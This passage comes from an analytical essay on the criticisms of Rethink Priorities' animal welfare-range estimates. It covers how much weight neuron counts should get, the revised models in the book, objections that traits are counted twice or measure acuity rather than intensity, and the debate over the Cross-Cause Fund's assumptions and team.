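Raw neuron counts also give odd results for large animals. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but most of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly controls movement. David Mathers, who had been a paid intern on the project and has a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness, could not think of any philosopher or scientist who held that more neurons make experiences more intense. He later asked readers not to rely much on this, because he had not searched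 the literature. Laing replied that hardly anyone outside effective altruism had compared the intensity of pain between species, which makes the absence of known supporters weak evidence against the view.

Some critics still prefer neuron counts to behaviour. One of them argued that video game characters would pass many behavioural tests although they obviously feel nothing, so strong evidence has to come from inside the brain. This is a better objection to the team's probabilities of sentience than to its welfare ranges, which estimate how much an animal feels, assuming it feels something. The argument also gives no reason to count neurons rather than study what the neurons do.

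Shriver recommended neuron counts as one contributor among many to an overall estimate. Laing objected that Rethink Priorities had then given them no meaningful role, and he suspected a weight below 5%. The actual weight was one ninth, or 11%, but he was largely right that neuron counts had little effect, because one model in nine barely moves a median.

### How much weight would change the result

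Grilo worked out how far the team would have had to rely on neuron counts to get Laing's lower figures. Call the original estimate R, the estimate from neurons alone N, and the weight on neurons w. The combined estimate is wN + (1 − w)R. For this to be m times smaller than R, it must equal R/m, which gives

w = (1 − 1/m) / (1 − N/R).

For chickens, Grilo used N = 0.00244 and R = 0.332. A fivefold cut then requires a weight of about 81% on neuron counts, and a hundredfold cut requires 99.7%. For shrimp, which have about a millionth as many neurons as humans, a fivefold cut requires 80%. The fivefold figures are similar because, in an ordinary average, a model that gives a value near zero can reduce the result by no more than the percentage weight it receives. Fischer made the same point when he said that 20% credence in a welfare range of zero, which lowers the estimates by 20%, would not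 cut them tenfold.

However, the conclusion depends on the kind of average. A geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates, is much more sensitive to very low values.

| Cut in the estimate | Chickens, ordinary average | Chickens, geometric mean | Shrimp, ordinary average | Shrimp, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 34% | 8% | 33% | 4% |
| 5 times | 81% | 33% | 80% | 16% |
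| 100 times | 99.7% | 94% | 99% | 45% |

The median falls slowly at first as neuron counts gain weight, then drops to roughly the neuron-count figure once they hold more than half the weight. For chickens, that would cut the median more than a hundredfold, so Laing's original number was less far-fetched for the published medians than Grilo's formula implies.

A donor maximising expected welfare needs the ordinary average, which supports Fischer and Grilo's position but brings back Carl Shulman's worry about the choice of unit. Suppose neuron counts get one ninth of the weight and 0.332 gets the rest. If a human's value is fixed at 1, a chicken averages 0.295. If a chicken's value is fixed at 1, a human averages 48 chickens, which makes a chicken worth 0.021 of a human. These answers differ by a factor of 14, so Fischer's claim that the team could rely considerably more on neuron counts "without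 much impact" holds only with the human as the unit.

### The book's three models

In *Weighing Animal Welfare*, a book he edited for Oxford University Press, Fischer (2024) replaced the nine equally weighted models with three. The simple additive model, which sets the welfare range by the share of listed traits an animal shows, received 60% of the weight. The neurophysiological model, which uses neuron counts and other measures of the nervous system, received 30%. The equality model, which gives every sentient animal the human range and which the team had left out in 2023, received 10%. The book was about to appear when Laing wrote, so these changes were not a response to him. When Fischer announced the book, he said that the basic method had not changed and that he stood by the main finding. The *Weighing Animal Welfare* companion page describes the results as "tentative, proof-of-concept".

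The mean estimate for shrimp fell by more than half, from 0.190 in 2023 to 0.080 in the book. The 2023 mean is Duffy's, and Grilo describes the book's figures as expected values, which are means. The other 2023 figure, 0.031, was a median, so comparing it with the book's 0.080 would wrongly suggest a large increase.

The equality model has a large effect on a mean, but the same 10% weight would barely change a median. With 10% of the weight on a range of 1, the mean cannot fall below 0.1 before the adjustment for sentience, whatever the results of the other two models. The table shows roughly how much the equality model contributes by itself, by multiplying this minimum by the team's mean probabilities of sentience from 2023.

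| Animal | Equality model alone | Whole 2023 median | Whole 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 0.088 | 0.332 | 0.326 |
| Bees | 0.047 | 0.071 | 0.148 |
| Shrimp | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.190 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.029 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| Silkworms | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.018 |

If the book's probabilities are similar, more than half of the 0.080 figure for shrimp comes from the equality model. So for the smallest animals, giving that model a weight of 10% rather than 1% affects the result more than most of the evidence about their behaviour does.

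Grilo objected that such weights are close to arbitrary and found only one line about them in the book. He argued that people who are unsure rarely give any model a tiny weight, even when a tiny weight is correct. He imagined asking seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with the 2nd, the 20th or the 200th power of distance. If 60% chose the 2nd power, which is right, and 20% chose each of the others, the average answer would be a power of about 45, but the sensible conclusion would be that the children do not know.

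The comparison is only partly fair, because physicists have measurements that rule out the 200th power, while nobody has evidence that rules out equal welfare ranges. In a later discussion, one of Grilo's opponents argued that a shrimp's small brain makes it much more likely that the shrimp feels nothing, but not much more likely that it has only small feelings. Grilo found this hard to believe, because it implies that a human the size of a galaxy would have no more welfare than an ordinary one. He suggested that weights should vary about as widely as the results they lead to. For possible ranges of 1, 10^-10 and 10^-100, he would give weights of about 10^-100, 10^-10 and nearly 1. That yields an expected range of about 10^-20, which comes entirely from the rule that larger answers deserve less weight. He is right that the book does little to justify its 10%, but his alternative has no better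 support.

In 2026 Grilo reported that raising an animal's neuron count, as a fraction of the human count, to the power 0.188 comes close to reproducing the book's figures. For shrimp, a fraction of 10^-6 gives 0.075, compared with 0.080 in the book. With this exponent, an animal's welfare range halves when its neuron count falls by a factor of about 40. Grilo considered any exponent from 0 to 2 a reasonable guess. For shrimp, an exponent of 0.5 would give 0.001, and an exponent of 1 would give 0.000001. He estimated that with an exponent of at least 0.61, the total welfare of humans outweighs that of the main farmed animals.

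The fit does not show that neurons determine how intensely an animal feels. The book's figures already include neuron counts through the neurophysiological model, and animals with more neurons may score higher on the additive model because they have more of the listed abilities. Animals with small brains also tend to have a lower probability of sentience. The equality model keeps the lowest figures from falling far, which helps explain the small exponent.

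## 2025 and 2026: whether the proxies measure intensity, and what the team concedes

The count of traits carries 60% of the weight in the book, so later critics examined what such a count can measure. In *Two critiques of Rethink Priorities’ Moral Weights project*, a LessWrong writer named Bill attributed the high figures for small animals to this count. In his view, the neurophysiological model lowers those figures by only about 30%, while the equality model and the probabilities of sentience are the researchers' own judgements. He therefore directed both of his objections at the traits.

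### Counting one trait several times

Pigs earn five points, one for each "likely yes" on anxiety-like, fear-like, depression-like and panic-like behaviour and on flexible self-protection. Bill thinks these are five ways of asking whether an animal behaves as if it feels bad. A pig that shows fear almost certainly shows anxiety and panic too, so he says separate points inflate its score.

Whether they do depends on the rest of the list. The score is a share of the human total, so merging five traits into one also lowers the human total by four points. The table uses three invented animals and a list of ten traits, five of them signs of distress. The last column counts the five signs of distress as one trait, scored by the share of them the animal shows.

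| Animal | Signs of distress (of 5) | Other traits (of 5) | Score with ten separate traits | Score with distress as one trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Bill's objection holds for animals like A, which score better on the crowded part of the list than elsewhere. For invertebrates, the crowding may have the opposite effect. Fischer had earlier attributed much of the gap between invertebrates and humans to the number of proxies and the focus on cognitive ones, and he expected traits tied to pleasure and pain to show smaller differences. The obvious way to check was the Grouped Proxy Model, which the team built and then left out.

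Overlap also makes an estimate look more certain than it is. If an animal has a 50% chance of showing each of five unrelated traits, it has about a 3% chance of showing all five. If the five are really one trait, that chance is 50%. A simulation that draws overlapping traits separately will therefore produce too narrow a spread.

Fischer replied that the double-counting objection was "totally fair" and that the team had discussed it. He found it hard to solve within an approach based on what traits do for an animal, and said he was now more interested in combining very different methods of estimation. He added that if the traits relevant to intensity do cluster heavily, that would be some evidence that welfare ranges don't differ much. This would follow if an animal with any of the traits had most of what makes human feelings intense, but not if the traits cluster only because researchers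 have several names for one behaviour, which is Bill's explanation.

Bill also had a more basic worry, which grouping cannot fix. Using any trait on the list as evidence assumes that a behaviour's function predicts how strongly the animal feels, even if the process behind it uses a thousandth as many neurons. If that is false, thirty traits are no better evidence than one. Fischer's plan to combine different methods is a sensible answer, because a method that doesn't rely on behaviour would not fail for the same reason.

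Fischer objected to one of Bill's summaries, that 14 bees equal one human. He said the team claims only that people who care about nothing except the intensity of feelings should probably put a year of bee suffering within a factor of ten of a year of human suffering. He called this the more modest claim, but it is bolder than the views the team published in 2023, which allow that a bee's range could be a thousandth of a human's.

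### What a fly's score says about the test

Black soldier flies have only about 100,000 neurons, yet by Bill's count they show 12 of 46 traits, including fear-like and depression-like behaviour, personality and hyperalgesia (heightened sensitivity to pain). This could mean that flies feel more than people assumed, or that the traits are poor evidence.

Bill argued that Bayes' theorem calls for some of both. His example priors were a 20% chance that depression-like behaviour predicts sentience and a 0.01% chance that black soldier flies are sentient. He noted that the result depends on how often an animal would behave this way without feeling anything, which he left unspecified.

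Suppose that rate is 10%, and that if the behaviour does predict sentience, all sentient animals show it and no others do. The chance that the proxy is good and the fly is sentient is then 0.2 × 0.0001, or 0.00002. The chance that the proxy is bad and the fly shows the behaviour anyway is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Observing the behaviour therefore lowers trust in the proxy from 20% to 0.00002 / 0.08002, or about 0.025%. The table repeats the calculation for other priors.

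| Prior that flies are sentient | Trust in the proxy afterwards | Probability of sentience afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.025% | 0.035% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 20% | 28% |
| 30% | 43% | 60% |

In this set-up, the fly's behaviour supports the proxy only if the probability that the fly is sentient is higher than the probability that a creature without feelings would behave that way.

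Fischer granted that the priors matter this much, but thought 0.01% "probably overconfident, given how poorly we understand consciousness generally". He has a good case, but a somewhat higher prior does not make the proxy reliable. At 1%, the team's minimum for invertebrates, trust in the proxy still falls to 2.4%. The proxy needs a prior above 10% or a much lower false-alarm rate, which nobody has measured. The team can't use its median of 22% for black soldier flies as the prior, because it based that figure partly on the flies' behaviour.

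The calculation also concerns the probability of sentience, not the welfare range, so someone already convinced that flies are sentient can accept it and keep the trait scores. To extend it to intensity, Bill would need a prior that a sentient fly's feelings are faint, and Fischer thinks people should set aside priors of that kind.

### Fine distinctions and strong feelings

In August 2026 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that most of the evidence bears on acuity, the number of different levels of pleasure and pain an animal can tell apart, rather than on intensity. The writer imagined a man who can feel the slight discomfort of a warm room and the worst agony, but nothing in between. He has very low acuity but the full human range of intensity. Another creature might distinguish trillions of levels of pain, none of them worse than a pinprick.

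The project had assumed that intensity increases with the complexity of the choices an animal faces, because an animal with many competing problems needs feelings of different strengths to rank them. The writer replied that such an animal needs more levels of feeling, but not necessarily stronger feelings. For example, an ant might have only two levels of pain, with mild hunger and the fear of drowning both at level 1 and starvation at level 2. If the ant is slightly hungry and sees a leaf floating on a puddle, it may well risk drowning to get the leaf.

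Evolution could correct this mistake in two ways. It could add a level 1.5 for dangers such as drowning, which divides the existing scale more finely. Or it could move starvation up to a new level 3 and put drowning at level 2, which stretches the scale. Both changes improve the ant's choices and raise its acuity, but only the second lets it feel anything worse than before.

The project's own researchers had noticed the problem. In 2024, Shriver and colleagues drew on an unpublished draft by the philosopher Henry Shevlin to describe the same two routes, and saw no particular reason to assume that evolution had widened the range of intensities. Fischer had relied on the distinction between intensity and acuity in 2023, in his example of animals with three grades of pain and animals with 99. But the more independent intensity is of acuity, the less researchers can learn about welfare ranges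 from a list of abilities.

There are some reasons to expect animals with more complex nervous systems to be capable of more intense pain. Overwhelming pain could endanger a simple animal, which might be so intent on finding food that it forgot to drink, and strong pain might take more energy to produce. If so, the first sentient animals probably felt only mild pain, and the range of intensity widened as nervous systems became more complex. The writer answered that a starving animal may need a signal strong enough to override everything else, and that nobody knows whether worse pain takes more energy. Evolution must also have widened the range at least once, when feeling first appeared, but after that it could have just divided the range more finely. The writer declined to give each possibility a 50% chance, because having no idea which is true is different from thinking them equally likely.

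This argument doesn't favour humans over animals, because if acuity and intensity are unrelated, a bee's worst pain could be as bad as a person's or close to nothing. But it does undermine any decision that needs a fairly exact ratio between welfare ranges. The writer cited an estimate that donors who maximise expected value should help farmed insects rather than chickens if a chicken's welfare range is less than about 8.5 times an insect's. The project's 2023 medians put a chicken's welfare range at about 26 times a black soldier fly's as published, and about 6 times after roughly undoing the adjustment for sentience.

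Wladimir Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim work at the Welfare Footprint Institute, which estimates how long animals spend in pain of different strengths. They suggested measuring how much energy and processing pain systems require, to find out whether the simplest nervous systems could support extreme pain. Alonso's personal guess is that mice feel pain about as strongly as primates do, and that worms do not. He pointed to studies of vertebrates in which stronger pain goes with more nerve activity, though he called the link a working hypothesis. One reader objected that such studies presumably compare an individual with itself at different moments, so they would not show that a fly feels less than a human because its nervous system is less active.

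Behaviour is also hard to use as a measure of intensity. The institute calls pain "disabling" when it takes priority over most other behaviour and rules out enjoyment. A fly's strongest pain might have these effects even if it were faint by human standards. Alonso confirmed that the institute's categories refer to human intensities and that behaviour alone cannot place another species on the scale. This weakens St. Jules's proposal to look for panic, since panic may show that pain overrides an animal's other behaviour without showing how intense the pain is.

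The philosopher Heather Browning analyses this general problem in her papers on comparing welfare within and across species. When two animals differ on some measure of welfare, either their feelings differ or the measure relates to feelings differently in each animal, and the data are consistent with both explanations. It is reasonable to assume that the measure works the same way in two hens, but this assumption becomes weaker the more two species differ. Adding more traits would not solve the problem, because the same doubt applies to each new trait.

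None of this work has yet produced a rival set of figures. The Welfare Footprint Institute publishes its estimates without correcting for differences between species. Its *AI assisted tools* include a chatbot for scaling between species, but the institute treats the chatbot's output as a draft rather than a validated estimate.

### Whether someone else should try

In *Is now the time to add to RP's great work?* (June 2025), Laing called for researchers from outside effective altruism, some of them sceptical about animal sentience, to start a new project almost from scratch, without anyone from the original team. He admitted that the new project might turn out worse than the original, and that the science might not have advanced enough to justify the cost. But he thought a question this important needed more than one attempt. He also found it strange that Rethink Priorities did not seem to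 have changed its numbers or methods after criticism.

That last complaint leaves out the book's revised models, as Fischer pointed out in his reply. He blamed a lack of funding for the absence of other updates. He welcomed work from other angles, including ones "unfriendly to animals". He also said the project was "badly named", because welfare ranges are not moral weights in the full sense.

The team hoped to combine its existing data using a Bayesian method adapted from its Digital Consciousness Model. Grilo worried that this would only refine the probabilities of sentience, which he thought were much less uncertain than how much sentient animals feel. The team replied that it would apply the method to capacity for welfare. A Bayesian model could address Bill's objection about double counting if its builders specified which traits depend on one another, but it would still need an assumption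 about how traits relate to intensity.

Fischer preferred a consortium to separate teams, because a full assessment would have to cover theories of welfare, missing data, moral theories and much else. Laing still wanted independence, even if quality suffered somewhat. Laing's design is better for testing the judgement calls, because a consortium can pool knowledge but cannot show whether separate teams would reach similar figures. One commenter suggested using two teams with opposite starting sympathies and having each fix its methods in advance. Another thought a few people could reuse the project's data and focus on the likely points of dispute, such as measures based on neuron counts and whether invertebrates can feel unbearable pain.

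### The defence in June 2026

James Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, collected many of the known objections and added some of his own. He argued that replacing the project's 48 traits with 5,000 narrow ones would probably favour animals with more sophisticated minds. He also argued that if some traits multiply one another's effects, each new trait should add more than the last, and the ranges would change enormously. He thought other experts would have made different choices at almost every step. As an example of misplaced confidence, he mentioned a blogger who used the project's estimates to call the Shrimp Welfare Project the world's most effective charity.

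Fischer agreed with all of Brobin's limitations. He added that correcting them would move the figures in different directions, since filling gaps in research would raise the estimates for fish and flies, while scoring traits by degree would lower estimates. "The models are toy models; no one should trust them on their own," he wrote. He acknowledged several failures of communication, including that the team had not sufficiently stressed the reasoning behind the models. The team had started from general arguments that, under hedonism, species probably differ little in how intensely they can feel. It had then chosen an approach that minimises unjustified differences, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims a difference.

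This is a large concession, given that in 2023 Fischer advised people who wanted placeholder moral weights to use the published medians. By 2026 he rested the case mainly on the starting presumption, which critics of the trait scores had hardly discussed. The presumption needs its own defence, because a sceptic could just as easily put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a fly and a human feel with similar intensity.

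The method does not follow the principle consistently either. The 2023 calculation gave no credit for unstudied traits, so a gap in research could create a difference between species that no evidence justified. A team that placed the burden of proof on differences would have given animals the benefit of the doubt on those traits, as Fischer's point about fish and flies implies.

He also told Brobin that people should have equally low confidence in the alternatives. That is a fair reply to anyone who uses neuron counts instead, but it gives donors no reason to prefer the project's figures.

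### The weights behind the Cross-Cause Fund

On 20 May 2026, three weeks before that exchange, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations between global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities said the fund was based partly on the Moral Weight Project. By the end of the fund's first round, it had distributed more than $700,000.

At launch, the fund's model combined 14 worldviews, each with its own animal weights, attitude to risk and concern for the distant future, rather than applying a single set of the project's figures. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* also separates the probability that an animal matters morally at all from how much its suffering counts if it does. The published welfare ranges had multiplied the two together. Helping a chicken with a 50% chance of feeling pain as much as a human does has the same expected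 value as helping a chicken certain to feel half as much. But a donor who dislikes risk may prefer to help the second, because helping the first is a gamble.

Using several worldviews fits Fischer's warnings better than using one number per species. But the staff still choose the weights and decide how much credence each worldview gets, and these choices matter a great deal for the smallest animals. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* lists among the model's main limitations that small changes to invertebrate weights can substantially shift animal welfare funding.

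Donors can try other assumptions in a companion quiz, the Donor Compass. At launch, the lowest weight it offered for shrimp was 0.1% of the human weight, apart from the answer that only humans matter. Grilo objected that a reasonable person could choose a weight a thousand times lower based on neuron counts. Rethink Priorities replied that the quiz was a simplification and that people with detailed views should use the advanced mode.

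Laing raised the team's make-up again. He had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank the researchers' interests based on their earlier work. He reported that half had been strong advocates for animal welfare, none seemed to have a special interest in global health, and two had been deeply involved in the Moral Weight Project. He did not dispute the quality of the work, but thought that a model with so many subjective choices needed a more balanced team, especially now that it directed donations.

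Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, answered that no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased on this question, including his own. He said Laing had listed the wrong people. The project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, had begun her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher, and the organisation's global health staff had commented on the assumptions. Laing had taken his names from a team page linked from the fund's website, an understandable mistake because Rethink Priorities says it drew the project team mostly from that group and one other.

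Davis compared Laing's method to explaining GiveWell's malaria recommendations by counting its malaria specialists, when GiveWell might have hired them because malaria matters. He asked Laing for specific inputs that looked wrong. Laing replied that Rethink Priorities had seemed "pretty impervious to criticism" and had met objections with polite, well-reasoned refutations. Fischer's answers to Bill and Brobin do not fit that description, since he made a concession to each, though neither came with new figures.

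Davis is right that published inputs let critics challenge each choice. But if a mild preference affected hundreds of defensible choices, critics would find no single error. A second team's results could help reveal the preference, and Davis wished that other groups were building such models.
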